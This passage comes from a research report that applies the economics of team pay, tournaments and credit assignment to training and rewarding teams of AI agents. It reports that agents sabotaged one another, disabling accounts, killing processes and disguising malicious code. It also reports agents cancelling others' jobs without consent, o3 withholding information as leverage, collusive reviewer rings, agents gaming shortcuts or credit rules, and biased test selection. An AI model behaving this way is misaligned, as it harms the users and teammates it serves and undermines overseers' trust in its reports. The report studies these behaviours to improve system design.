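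Malenfant exposed the shortcut by freezing the prompts and changing where the unsafe option lay. Team success for Muse with optimised prompts dropped to 12.5% when the unsafe option's position no longer depended on the visible values, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one. Muse without optimised prompts succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in the same two settings. Three optimised prompts for Opus also reached 100% in the original setting, so the team score could not distinguish the one that queried every time from the two that used the shortcut. The querying prompt still succeeded 100% of the time in both changed settings, while the other two failed as Muse's optimised prompts had.

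Whether this counts as shirking depends on what the principal wants. In the original setting, a team that is always right without making queries is efficient. But a reviewer agent could similarly learn that the security holes in its training tasks are always in the longest file, and then stop reading the other files.

CREDIT, Malenfant's alternative, rewards a query only for the difference it makes. It works in four steps:

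1. It creates "twins", which are cases with identical visible text but different unsafe options. No rule based on the visible text can solve them all.
2. It replays each twin with the agent's query and without it, and subtracts the best score without the query from the score with it. The result includes the cost of the query and the lost reward for the agent's own question.
3. It gives the agent credit only if it queried in every twin, and the credit equals the smallest gain across the twins, or zero if any gain is negative.
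4. It improves the instructions for querying, for passing on warnings and for using them one at a time, then all together. GEPA still proposes the wording, but CREDIT chooses among the proposals.

With the payoffs above, a query raises the pair's average score by 0.35 if the teammate would otherwise choose wrongly, and lowers it by 0.225 if the teammate would have chosen correctly anyway. A single twin of the second kind reduces the credit to zero.

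With the CREDIT prompts, Muse and Opus queried every time and succeeded in every case, including in both changed settings. Smaller models improved less. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model queried 99% of the time in the original setting, but its teams succeeded only 42% of the time because agents often failed to pass on or use what they had learned. This was still far above the 3% they reached with ordinary GEPA.

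CREDIT can also produce too much checking. When the lowest-valued option is the unsafe one, the best option is safe and nobody needs a warning. Opus with CREDIT prompts still queried every time in these cases, and none of its queries improved the result. Without the prompts, it almost never queried and succeeded in every case. A company may accept this waste if a missed security hole is expensive. It must also be able to build the twins, for example by planting a known hole in one of two otherwise identical software changes and checking whether the reviewer's message alters what the author does.

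### Team pay in firms

Team pay often raises output, though few firms would use it if workers responded as Holmstrom's formula implies. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that moved over three years from paying each worker by the piece to paying groups for their joint output. Productivity rose by 14% on average. The earliest teams gained most, and the improvement shrank as more workers joined teams. Some of the gain may be due to who joined first and how the teams organised their work, rather than to team pay itself.

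In *Team Incentives and Performance* (2015), Friebel, Heinz and colleagues avoided both problems with a randomised trial at a German bakery chain. Staff in the chain's 193 shops already worked in teams of about seven, and 97 of the shops were offered a bonus from April to June 2014. A shop that met its monthly sales target earned €100, plus €50 for each percentage point above the target, up to €300. The staff shared the money in proportion to their hours.

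The incentive for each worker was weak. An average shop sold about €27,000 of goods a month, so an extra percentage point meant €270 in sales and €50 in bonus, or roughly €10 for each of the five or so eligible workers. Sales rose by about 3%, and so did customer visits, although some managers had expected free-riding to make the bonus useless. In the published version, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) report that each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in profit. The chain then extended the scheme to all its shops, and those that hadn't had the bonus before caught up.

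Friebel and colleagues attribute the gain to smoother operations. The shops served more customers, but customers didn't spend more per visit. Workers can use a quiet shift to prepare sandwiches for a busy one, or leave the oven to help a colleague with a queue. An individual bonus might have discouraged such help, but the trial could not test this because it compared the team bonus only with no bonus, and the chain did not measure individual sales.

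Economists often attribute the success of team pay to peer pressure, meaning that workers push one another to do their part. The bakery trial offers a test of this explanation because about 30% of the staff held small tax-free jobs and could not receive the bonus for tax reasons. The bonus's effect on sales fell quickly as these workers' share of a shop's staff rose, and vanished where they worked a large part of the hours. Colleagues who could earn the bonus evidently did not get the others to work harder. Friebel and colleagues conclude that workers' efforts depend on one another and that peer pressure has limits.

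*Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which equal sharing produced more team output than individual piece rates or a winner-takes-all prize, even though participants worked on separate tasks and their individual contributions were visible. An earlier version attributes the gain to less able workers, who may have felt guilty about living off the others. Participants preferred piece rates.

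The explanation from the bakery applies to AI teams better than guilt does. A tester that records exactly which line failed saves the author time, much as preparing sandwiches saves time for the next shift. The excluded workers also suggest that if a company trains the author and reviewer on the team score but rents a tester whose behaviour never responds to it, the trained agents may not be able to make up for the tester's neglect.

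### What a shared reward does to unmeasured work

The bakery bonus was tied to sales, which were close to what the chain wanted. Team pay looks worse when the score rises at someone else's expense. Danilov, Biemann and colleagues (2013), in *The dark side of team incentives*, ran an experiment with finance professionals who could benefit from recommending inferior investment products to customers. Loyalty to colleagues can reduce shirking, but when participants felt strongly attached to their group, they recommended inferior products significantly more often under team incentives than under individual ones.

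Team pay can also discourage reporting. *New study reveals unintended ethical faultline in team-based reward systems* (2024) describes research in which workers with team rewards were more likely than those with individual rewards to stay silent about a teammate's unethical conduct. According to AB magazine, the data came from several organisations, and the effect disappeared when the observer and the wrongdoer were on different teams. This fits a financial motive, since reporting someone on another team does not reduce the observer's bonus. A reviewer agent on a team reward has the same motive, because reporting that the author copied the expected answers into the code lowers the team's test score and therefore the reviewer's reward. Whether trained agents respond this way is an open question that the company can test by planting such code and counting the reports.

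Kenneth Corts (2007) argued in *Teams versus individual accountability* that shared accountability can still ease the multitask problem when each agent's result captures something that the other's leaves out. Making workers jointly responsible for several tasks gives the firm more measures for balancing each worker's incentives, but exposes the workers to more risk.

In the earlier worked example, rewarding the author agent on tests alone gave a net gain of 0.125. Suppose the company also runs an attack program against each finished change and treats the outcome as the reviewer's result. If each agent is rewarded only for its own result, the author still has no reason to write secure code. If both are rewarded for both results, with a reward strength of 1 on each, the author increases both kinds of effort by 0.625 and the net gain rises to 0.625, the highest possible. The drawback for AI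 agents is extra noise rather than extra risk, because the author's reward now also varies with the reviewer's work. Sharing rewards does not help with outputs that neither result reflects, such as maintainability.

### Team size, and whom to reward most

In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray analyses a model in which a designer sets both the number of agents and their rewards. For teams of the ideal size, the best rewards are the same in every environment, although the ideal size varies. A company facing a different kind of project should therefore change the number of agents and keep the rewards the same. The result also holds when a supervising agent manages the team, in which case the best supervisors should work with the best workers. However, Malenfant's experiments show that adding agents under unchanged rewards can destroy cooperation in one model and barely affect it in another,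 so the company should measure effort again whenever it enlarges a team. In the bakeries, though, the bonus worked at least as well in larger shops.

Equal rewards are not always best when the principal has to pay for them. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, study a principal that sees only the outcome of a joint project and wants to maximise profit after paying the team. At the optimum, the following product is the same for every agent that receives incentive pay:

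productivity × centrality × value of an extra dollar to the agent.

Productivity is how much an agent's own effort improves the team's performance. Centrality is how much its effort changes the other agents' incentives to work, including indirect effects through third agents. A tester that writes clear failure reports makes the author's debugging more productive, which strengthens the author's incentive to work. Two reviewers who read the same file weaken each other's incentives, because each can rely on the other. If agents value extra dollars less as their pay rises, those with high productivity and centrality must receive more. For instance, if the value of pay is proportional to its square root, an agent whose productivity times centrality is twice another's receives four times the pay.

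Dasaratha and colleagues find that a principal who ignores strong spillovers can miss most of the available profit. Pay should concentrate on the most productive agents when agents can easily replace one another, and be more equal when the job needs everyone's effort. But an agent whose work becomes more useful to others should not always get a larger share, because the best contract for the whole team changes too. Dasaratha and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the spillovers under the current contract and adjusting pay in small steps. This works well if spillovers are moderate or the whole team is closely connected. But if the team consists of nearly separate groups with strong spillovers inside them, a small measurement error can send the money to the wrong group.

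The formula is useful to a company that pays outside agents from a limited budget. It matters much less for training rewards, which don't come out of a budget. Dasaratha and colleagues also assume that when a contract allows several stable outcomes, the team settles on the one that is best for the principal. Malenfant's game has two stable outcomes at its usual payoffs, and groups of ten Opus agents mostly ended up near the one in which no agent helps.

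## Rewarding each agent's own result, and when agents withhold help or sabotage

The software company can avoid the noise and free-riding of a team reward by rewarding the author agent only for passed tests and the tester agent only for finishing the test run on time. But an agent then gains nothing by helping, and ranking the two agents gives each a reason to hinder the other.

### How much an agent helps or harms

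Return to the rule with weight a on an agent's own measured output and weight b on its teammate's. Suppose that an agent can change its teammate's output by x, at a cost to itself of k·x²/2. A positive x is help and a negative x is harm. The agent gains b·x from the change, so it stops where the marginal gain b equals the marginal cost k·x:

x = b ÷ k.

With k = 0.5, the agent helps its teammate by one unit when b is 0.5, does nothing when b is 0, and harms the teammate by one unit when b is −0.5.

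Language models also put some weight, d, on a teammate's output for reasons other than the reward, so an agent chooses x = (b + d) ÷ k. A model with d = 0.2 helps even under an individual reward and starts to sabotage only when b falls below −0.2. When helping takes almost no effort, k is close to zero and the agent's choice depends almost entirely on the sign of b + d. An experiment in which helping doesn't affect the helper's payoff therefore measures mainly the model's disposition. Changing the payoffs while keeping the model the same measures the effect of the reward.

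The formula treats the cost of helping as separate from the agent's own work, but an agent with a fixed token budget has to take the tokens for helping from its own task. Suppose a thousand tokens can raise the agent's own output by 1 unit or its teammate's by 3. With a = 1, the agent helps only if 3b is greater than 1. Raising b from 0 to 0.3 therefore changes nothing, while raising it to 0.4 moves the whole budget to helping, at least until returns diminish.

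Hideshi Itoh reached a related conclusion about human workers in *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (1991). The principal does best with either a clear division of labour or substantial mutual help, and seldom with a little help. Paying for help is most worthwhile when the first bit of help is almost no burden to the helper and when the recipient responds by working harder.

Both patterns appear in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which teams of 10 to 80 agents built a web game. All the games were poor. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes but hardly touched one another's files. Agents on Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of their changes. Agents on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also shared files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned many. The agents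 had no stated payoffs, so these differences come from the models.

### Prizes for the better agent

A tournament gives a prize to the agent with the higher score. If each unit of lead raises an agent's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, a prize of 4 points adds 1 point of expected reward per unit of lead, whether the agent raises its own score or lowers its teammate's. The prize therefore works like a relative reward with a = 1 and b = −1. In the next table, the cost of effort is half its square and k is 4, so harming a teammate by one unit costs four times as much as one unit of effort. The net gain is the pair's output minus both agents' costs of effort and harm.

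| Prize | Effort per agent | Sabotage per agent | Pair's output | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0 |

A larger prize increases both effort and sabotage. If sabotage were impossible, the best prize would be 4, with a net gain of 1. With sabotage, the best prize is 2.4. If sabotage were as easy as work, it would cancel all the effort, and the pair would produce nothing at any prize. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), Edward Lazear used this link between prizes and sabotage to explain why firms often keep pay differences small among workers who can harm one another.

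*Incentives for Helping on the Job* (Drago and Garvey, 1993) adds a supervisor who can partly tell who helped whom. The supervisor's ratings credit a share c of the benefit to the helper and the rest to the agent that received the help. The weight on helping becomes the strength of the prize times (2c − 1). Lazear's case is c = 0. At c = 0.5 the prize no longer discourages help, and at c = 1 it rewards help as strongly as the agent's own work. A company that can see in its logs which agent supplied the crucial error message can get closer to c = 1 than most employers can.

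Shrinking the prize has no effect when it is the only term in a standardised training reward, so the company has to raise b relative to a instead. Such training also compares attempts with one another, but this gives agents no reason for sabotage because separate attempts cannot interfere. Selection can give them a reason if the company keeps the better of two agents that share a workspace, because each gains when the other fails.

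So far each agent has looked after itself. If two agents maximise their joint reward instead, they receive

r1 + r2 = (a + b) × (output 1 + output 2).

With a = 1 and b = −1, the agents' rewards sum to zero whatever they do. Together they gain nothing from sabotage or effort, so if effort has any downside, they do best to stop working. The same problem arises if a company trains one set of weights on the sum of its agents' rewards, because every attempt then earns zero and provides no training signal.

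### Workers who held back, refused help or marked each other down

Fruit pickers on a British farm worked more slowly to avoid lowering each other's pay. In *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) compared the pickers' productivity under two pay schemes. One paid a rate per kilo that fell as the average speed in the field rose. The other was an ordinary piece rate, so one worker's speed had no effect on another's pay. The average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under the piece rate.

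Self-interest explains little of this gap. In a field of 40 equal pickers who each earn 1, a picker who doubles their speed raises the average by 2.5% and earns 1.95. The other 39 together lose the 0.95 that the fast picker gains. Pickers who ignored their effect on others' pay therefore had almost as much incentive to pick faster. Workers slowed down most alongside friends, and only where they could see one another, so Bandiera and colleagues rule out pure altruism. AI agents that can read each other's records could sustain a similar slowdown.

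To study how promotion prizes affect help between coworkers, Drago and Garvey surveyed non-supervisory staff at 23 Australian workplaces in 1988 and asked how often colleagues refused to let others use their tools or equipment. Of the 723 workers in the main analysis, 56% answered "never". Drago and Garvey could not observe prizes directly, so as a proxy they used the pay that some members of a work group received above what their schooling, job and experience would predict.

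Workers in groups with larger prizes helped each other less. Among groups with longer-serving members, raising the expected prize from about $30 to $63 a week lowered the predicted chance of a "never" answer from 52% to 42%, or to 47% after adjusting for differences in monitoring and task variety. The drop was smaller where supervisors and staff met often to discuss targets, as the model with c predicts. Workers in groups with larger prizes were also absent less, which suggests that prizes raised their own effort. The published version, Drago and Garvey (1998), again finds less help and more individual effort where promotion incentives are strong, and little effect of piece rates or profit-sharing. But firms choose their own pay schemes, so other differences between firms may explain some of these results, and lending tools is a narrow measure of help.

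Helping others can still lower one's own earnings under individual pay. *Helpless in finance* (2009), a survey of bank employees on individual performance pay, found that those who said they did not help co-workers earned significantly more. This fits b = 0 with a positive k, though people who help less may differ in other ways.

Laboratory experiments can observe sabotage directly. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) had participants do real work under piece rates or in a tournament, and in some sessions let them influence the result by assessing one another's output. The tournament raised effort only when participants could not do this. When they could, they undermined each other more in the tournament than under piece rates. Carpenter and colleagues report in an earlier version that the work, as rated by an independent auditor, also became sloppier,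 which further reduced the tournament's benefit. A reviewer agent is in the same position as these participants if it competes for a prize with the agent whose work it reviews.

*Sabotage in Tournaments* reports another experiment, in which wider gaps between the winner's and loser's pay increased both effort and sabotage. Participants sabotaged less when the instructions called the act "sabotage". The word doesn't change the pay incentives, so it must work through what people think of the act. A company could use the same word in its agents' instructions, but would have to test whether it changes their behaviour.

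### Free help that agents withheld

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, tested what language models do when both b and k are zero. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. At the start, 100 pieces of information are divided among the agents, and a public directory shows who holds what. Each agent always has two tasks that require four pieces each. Agents can request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks without limit and at no cost. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it and nothing for those that supplied the pieces. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

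The best policy is for each agent to request everything it needs, send whatever others request, and submit immediately. Requests made in one round lead to finished tasks in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy finished 204.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. When the system makes all the requests, a shortfall should come mainly from agents that don't send. When it answers all the requests, a shortfall should come from agents that fail to ask or submit. They also tested a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, and instructions that spelled out the best policy. The table gives output as a share of the program's 204 tasks.

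| Model | Basic game | Requests automated | Replies automated | Bonus for sending | Policy spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 80% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 62% | 69% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 60% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 67% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 33% | 37% |
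| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 7% | 10% |

The evidence that an agent was unwilling to help, rather than unable, is strongest for OpenAI's o3. It reached 95% of the optimum when the system answered every request, so it could do the rest of the job. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way.

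Yadav and colleagues say that agents gain nothing by withholding. That is true of any single exchange, but over 20 rounds an agent might hope to trade a piece for one it needs. Agents running on o3 may therefore have been bargaining for their own benefit rather than trying to harm others. Either way, they ignored the instruction to maximise the group's revenue.

The automation test is harder to interpret for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, which did much worse with automated requests than when they made the requests themselves. Unwillingness to send alone would not cause such a drop. In the basic game, o3-mini sent 95% as many truthful replies as it received requests, though that count includes some unsolicited help. The automated requests may have changed how these models behaved.

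The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. It was 10% of a task's value per piece, so a task that needs four pieces can generate up to $4,000 in bonuses, or 40% of its value. GPT-5-mini gained more from clear instructions than from the bonus, even though Yadav and colleagues classify it as unwilling. A company with a weak team should therefore try clearer instructions first, since they cost nothing. If it pays for help, it must avoid paying for useless messages. The experiment cancelled duplicates, but a tester agent could still split one useful log into twenty messages to earn more bonuses.

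These payoffs were stated in prompts, and sending did not change them in the basic game, so the differences between models reflect disposition and skill. Training on an individual reward can also stop agents from giving help that would not reduce their own reward, as it did in Jha and colleagues' number-sharing task.

In *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025), eight models chose how to divide points between themselves and a peer. One menu offered 5 points for the model and 7 for the peer, or 4 and 1, so a model could give up one point to reduce its peer's total by six. Some models sacrificed points to reduce a peer's advantage, which implies a negative d, while others took the most points for themselves. The prompts told models whether they were ahead or behind, which may have produced some of the rivalry.

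### Newer models and agents that serve different users

All eight models in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues date from 2025, but newer models still have trouble pooling information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were split among them. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The agents had no reason to hide anything, but the groups failed because agents did not mention what only they knew or did not press it against an apparent consensus.

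In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent works for a different person, so its instructions give it no direct stake in the others' success. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight token budget that is too small for all their jobs, and their agents can start, cancel or shrink any job. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single coordinator serving all the researchers achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

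Much of the loss came from agents that did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some agents also killed or shrank others' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this about 4 to 7 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents 0.6 times, and Opus 5 agents never. The payoffs were the same for all of them, so this difference comes from the models. A Claude model judged consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

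Runs with unauthorised interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Stopping a teammate's unimportant job can free tokens for an important one, so harming a teammate's result does not always harm the group. The company should decide who may stop jobs and by what criterion. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, Claude teams serving four or eight researchers outperformed even the single coordinator.

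Agents can also fail by being too considerate of others. In a fully booked clinic, agents had to displace routine appointments to fit in urgent patients, but Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. New instructions ruled out such alternatives and told agents to act on what they heard and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised the success rate from 71% to 95%. The coordinator without them reached 84%.

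Agents sometimes seemed to disregard a request only because they had not read it in time. In group orders for food and travel, agents overrode a user's explicit request in 65 to 77% of runs. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in its context in only 47 to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the rule. Before changing any rewards, a company should check whether its agents have read each other's messages.

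### Reviewers that favour their own group

In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated scientific conferences in which every author also reviews competitors' papers. Only the top 27% of papers are accepted, so a reviewer who lowers a rival's score can free a place for someone else, but runs a 1% risk of an audit that leads to a suspension.

Sabotage is more attractive to a ring, meaning a group of allied reviewers, than to a reviewer acting alone. Suppose that successful sabotage frees one place, which goes at random to one of 40 rejected papers. A lone reviewer who wrote two of them has a 5% chance of benefiting. A ring of five reviewers with two rejected papers each has a 25% chance of benefiting, while the risk of an audit stays the same.

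Li and colleagues then had language models play the game, with 50 agents and two rings of five. They first told ring members to maximise the ring's acceptances. In a separate test, they told them to maximise only their own. The table gives the share of sabotage opportunities that reviewers took.

| Model | Outside the rings | In a ring, shared goal | In a ring, own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 75% | 39% |
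| Qwen3.7-Flash | 13% | 30% | 26% |

The shared goal accounts for the drop between the last two columns. The rest of the gap is associated with membership itself. Under the own goal, 44% of the original gap between members and outsiders remained for DeepSeek, and 71% for Qwen. A numerical agent that calculated its own best choice under the same goal sabotaged slightly less inside a ring than outside. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to bias in favour of one's own group. Expected favours could explain part of it, because the game was repeated and the agents knew who their allies were. In either case, the company should avoid telling a reviewer that it belongs to one faction when it has to judge another faction's work.

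Raising the stakes by letting past scores determine how many papers an author could submit had mixed effects on sabotage. The sabotage rate rose from 10% to 61% among the numerical agents but only from 12% to 20% among DeepSeek agents outside rings, and it fell slightly among Qwen agents. Sabotage reduced the total quality of accepted papers among the numerical agents, but in the DeepSeek simulations with sabotage alone, total quality was 8 to 15% higher than in the honest ones. This may be because DeepSeek authors in those runs less often chose to submit nothing.

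Assigning reviewers at random makes it harder for allies to raise each other's scores. In a pool of 10,000, a ring of 20 got only 0.2% of its papers accepted through collusion under random assignment, but 71% when the conference granted 30% of the ring's requests to review each other's papers. Random assignment protects less against sabotage, because almost every paper a reviewer receives belongs to a rival.

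### Agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can become rivals without any ranking or prize. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The instructions didn't mention the other copies. Only one copy could succeed, so the instructions had the same effect as a negative b.

Agents on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. The incompatible instructions started these conflicts, but how they ended depended on the model. In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, sometimes after one agent had locked out the rest. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict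 ended by force or not at all.

A truce between agents may not give the principal what it wants. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to keep whichever version ran best. The agent writing in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then gave up the tasks their own users had set. Other agents asked a human to resolve the conflict, which is safer when the instructions themselves are at fault.

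The company can prevent much of this by checking that its agents' instructions are compatible and by limiting what each agent can do to the others. At least one agent in these runs noted that it had full administrative control of the server. In the formula x = (b + d) ÷ k, restricting permissions raises k for harmful actions but does not change k for help. A tester that can read the author's code and send it messages, but cannot stop the author's processes or edit its files, can still give nearly all the help the author needs.

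## Dividing credit for a joint result

Credit assignment is a compromise between team rewards and individual rewards. The company estimates how much of the team's score each agent produced and rewards the agent for that share, so an agent that helps a teammate earns reward when the help raises the score.

### Two ways to calculate a share

The difference reward compares the team's score with the score it would get if one agent were missing:

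difference reward = score with the whole team − score without this agent.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 in *A Value for n-Person Games*, uses more comparisons. It treats the agents as joining the team one at a time and credits each with the rise in the score when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. Researchers used both ideas to train teams of simpler agents before applying them to language models. Foerster and colleagues (2018) compared an agent's action with its alternatives while holding its teammates' actions fixed. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values, and Castellini and colleagues (2022) used difference rewards.

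Suppose the author agent alone scores 0.4, the author and tester 0.8, the author and reviewer 0.5, and all three 0.9. Any group without the author scores 0, because it has no code to test or review.

| Order of joining | Author | Tester | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author, tester, reviewer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Author, reviewer, tester | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tester, author, reviewer | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
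| Tester, reviewer, author | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer, author, tester | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reviewer, tester, author | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | **0.65** | **0.20** | **0.05** |
| **Difference reward** | **0.9** | **0.4** | **0.1** |

The Shapley values add up to the team's score of 0.9, so a company could use them to split a fixed fee. The difference rewards add up to 1.4, because the author and the tester each get full credit for points that require both of them.

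Difference rewards give a stronger incentive than Shapley values. Suppose that careful reading by the reviewer raises the score by 0.06 whenever the author takes part. The reviewer's difference reward rises by 0.06, but its Shapley value rises by only 0.03, and the other 0.03 goes to the author. If the company deducts 0.04 for the tokens that careful reading uses, a reviewer rewarded by its Shapley value does better by skimming. This is Holmstrom's dilution again, because Shapley values add up to exactly the joint result.

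Shapley values handle duplicated work better than difference rewards do. If two testers would each have found the same bug, the team would still find it without either one, so both get a difference reward of 0. The Shapley value splits the credit between them. A company that dismissed every agent with a difference reward of 0 would lose both testers and miss the bug.

The reviewer gets almost no credit under either method, even if it stops a security hole in half of all changes, because the score has no term for security. Dividing the score more precisely would not help, since credit methods divide only what the score contains. Suppose the company instead adds up to 0.5 points for resisting an attack program, and changes earn 0.1 points for this without the reviewer and 0.5 with it. The reviewer's Shapley value then rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and its difference reward rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

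### Reruns, noise and the missing agent

Difference rewards for three agents require four scores, one for the whole team and one for each team with an agent missing. Exact Shapley values require a score for every possible group, or 7 for three agents, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Sampling only some of the orders in which agents could join the team reduces the number of scores needed but makes the estimates noisier.

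How the company produces the score without the agent matters as much as the number of runs. If it keeps the teammates' work exactly as it was and removes only this agent's part, the teammates' good or bad luck cancels out. The correlation between the agent's contribution and its reward then rises to 1, from 1/√n under a team reward for n agents (0.5 for four). If it instead runs the whole job again without the agent, the teammates' luck differs between the two runs, and the correlation falls to

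1/√(2n − 1),

or 0.38 for four agents. Averaging many such reruns only brings it back to 0.5. Training that already compares several attempts at the same task is therefore better off without a baseline from fresh reruns.

Keeping the teammates' work fixed has its own drawback, because they might have worked differently without the agent. An author with no tester would probably run some tests itself. If that raised the score without the tester from 0.5 to 0.7, the tester's difference reward would be 0.2, half the earlier figure.

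The company also has to decide what replaces the missing agent. Even a mediocre author looks indispensable if nothing replaces it. If a cheap model takes its place and brings the team to 0.8, the author's credit falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which better shows whether the expensive model is worth its price. A baseline that is the same in every attempt doesn't affect training, because the formula for A subtracts the group average.

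An agent can also raise its difference reward by making its teammates depend on it. If the tester persuades the author not to check its own code, the team's score without the tester might drop from 0.5 to 0.3. The tester's difference reward then rises from 0.4 to 0.6, although the actual score is still 0.9.

### Removing one worker's report at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies this kind of credit to a language-model team that answers questions with the help of web searches. A planner divides up the question, and workers search and report back. All of them run on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The training method, called SHARP, hides one worker's report and checks whether the team's answer is still correct. The worker's credit is 1 if the answer is right only with the report, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The name refers to the Shapley value, but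 the method calculates a difference reward. Each worker's training reward is

0.9 × team result + 0.9 × credit + 0.1 × validity of its tool calls.

The planner's credit instead depends on the average positive credit of its workers.

SHARP scored an average of 32.6% across four benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for the best method that used only the team result. On the benchmark that supplied the training questions, SHARP scored 50.8% and the other method scored 47.0%, a difference of seven or eight questions out of 200. Crediting only the planner produced 0.6 points of that gain, and crediting only the workers produced 1 point. SHARP's reported 14% improvement over multi-agent methods is a relative increase over an average that includes an untrained team.

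The extra checks nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. A company that runs the team often enough could therefore save enough computation to make up for the longer training.

Even after this training, only 13% of workers had positive credit, and 4% had negative credit. The other 83% made no difference when SHARP removed them one at a time. Some of these were probably useless, but others may have duplicated one another's work, like the two testers.

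One example of a harmful worker shows how errors in the score carry over into credit. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team answered accordingly. Without the report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which matched the expected answer, so the worker lost reward for an accurate report.

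A planner could exploit the credit rule by assigning workers questions it could answer itself and then relying entirely on their reports. Its answers would fail whenever SHARP hid a report, so the workers would look essential and the planner's credit would rise.

### Agents that training silences

Some agents stop contributing because of how the training formula averages rewards. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems. One plans and monitors progress, the other carries out the steps, and both receive the same reward for a correct final answer. During training, the second agent increasingly left its messages blank or copied the planner's. The researchers measured a message's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the next message's probabilities changed.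 The second agent's influence fell almost to zero. The pair scored 75.0% on a mathematics benchmark before training and 74.4% afterwards. An instruction against trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6%.

Zhang and colleagues blame lazy agents on a training step that divides each attempt's effect on the model by its number of turns. Suppose two successful attempts each have an advantage of 1, but one takes two turns and the other takes six. Each turn is then reinforced with a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so when they succeeded, each turn was reinforced more strongly.

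The same division also makes the penalty for short failed attempts harsher, at −1/2 per turn instead of −1/6, not milder as Zhang and colleagues argue. Whether the formula favours short attempts overall therefore depends on how often they succeed.

The remedy removes the division by the number of turns and adds a reward for each message's influence on the next, averaged over similar messages in other attempts. It also lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again, with a reward if this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

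| Model size | One agent | Pair with ordinary training | Pair with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

Restoring the division by turns lowered the smaller model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 52.3% to 47.9%, and removing the influence reward lowered it to 45.3%. The division evidently hurts performance, though the theory does not fully explain why.

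A reviewer can influence the author without being useful, since reporting a bug that doesn't exist changes the author's next message a great deal. The reward for a correct final answer counteracts this, but a company that gave influence too much weight could end up with a disruptive reviewer instead of a lazy one.

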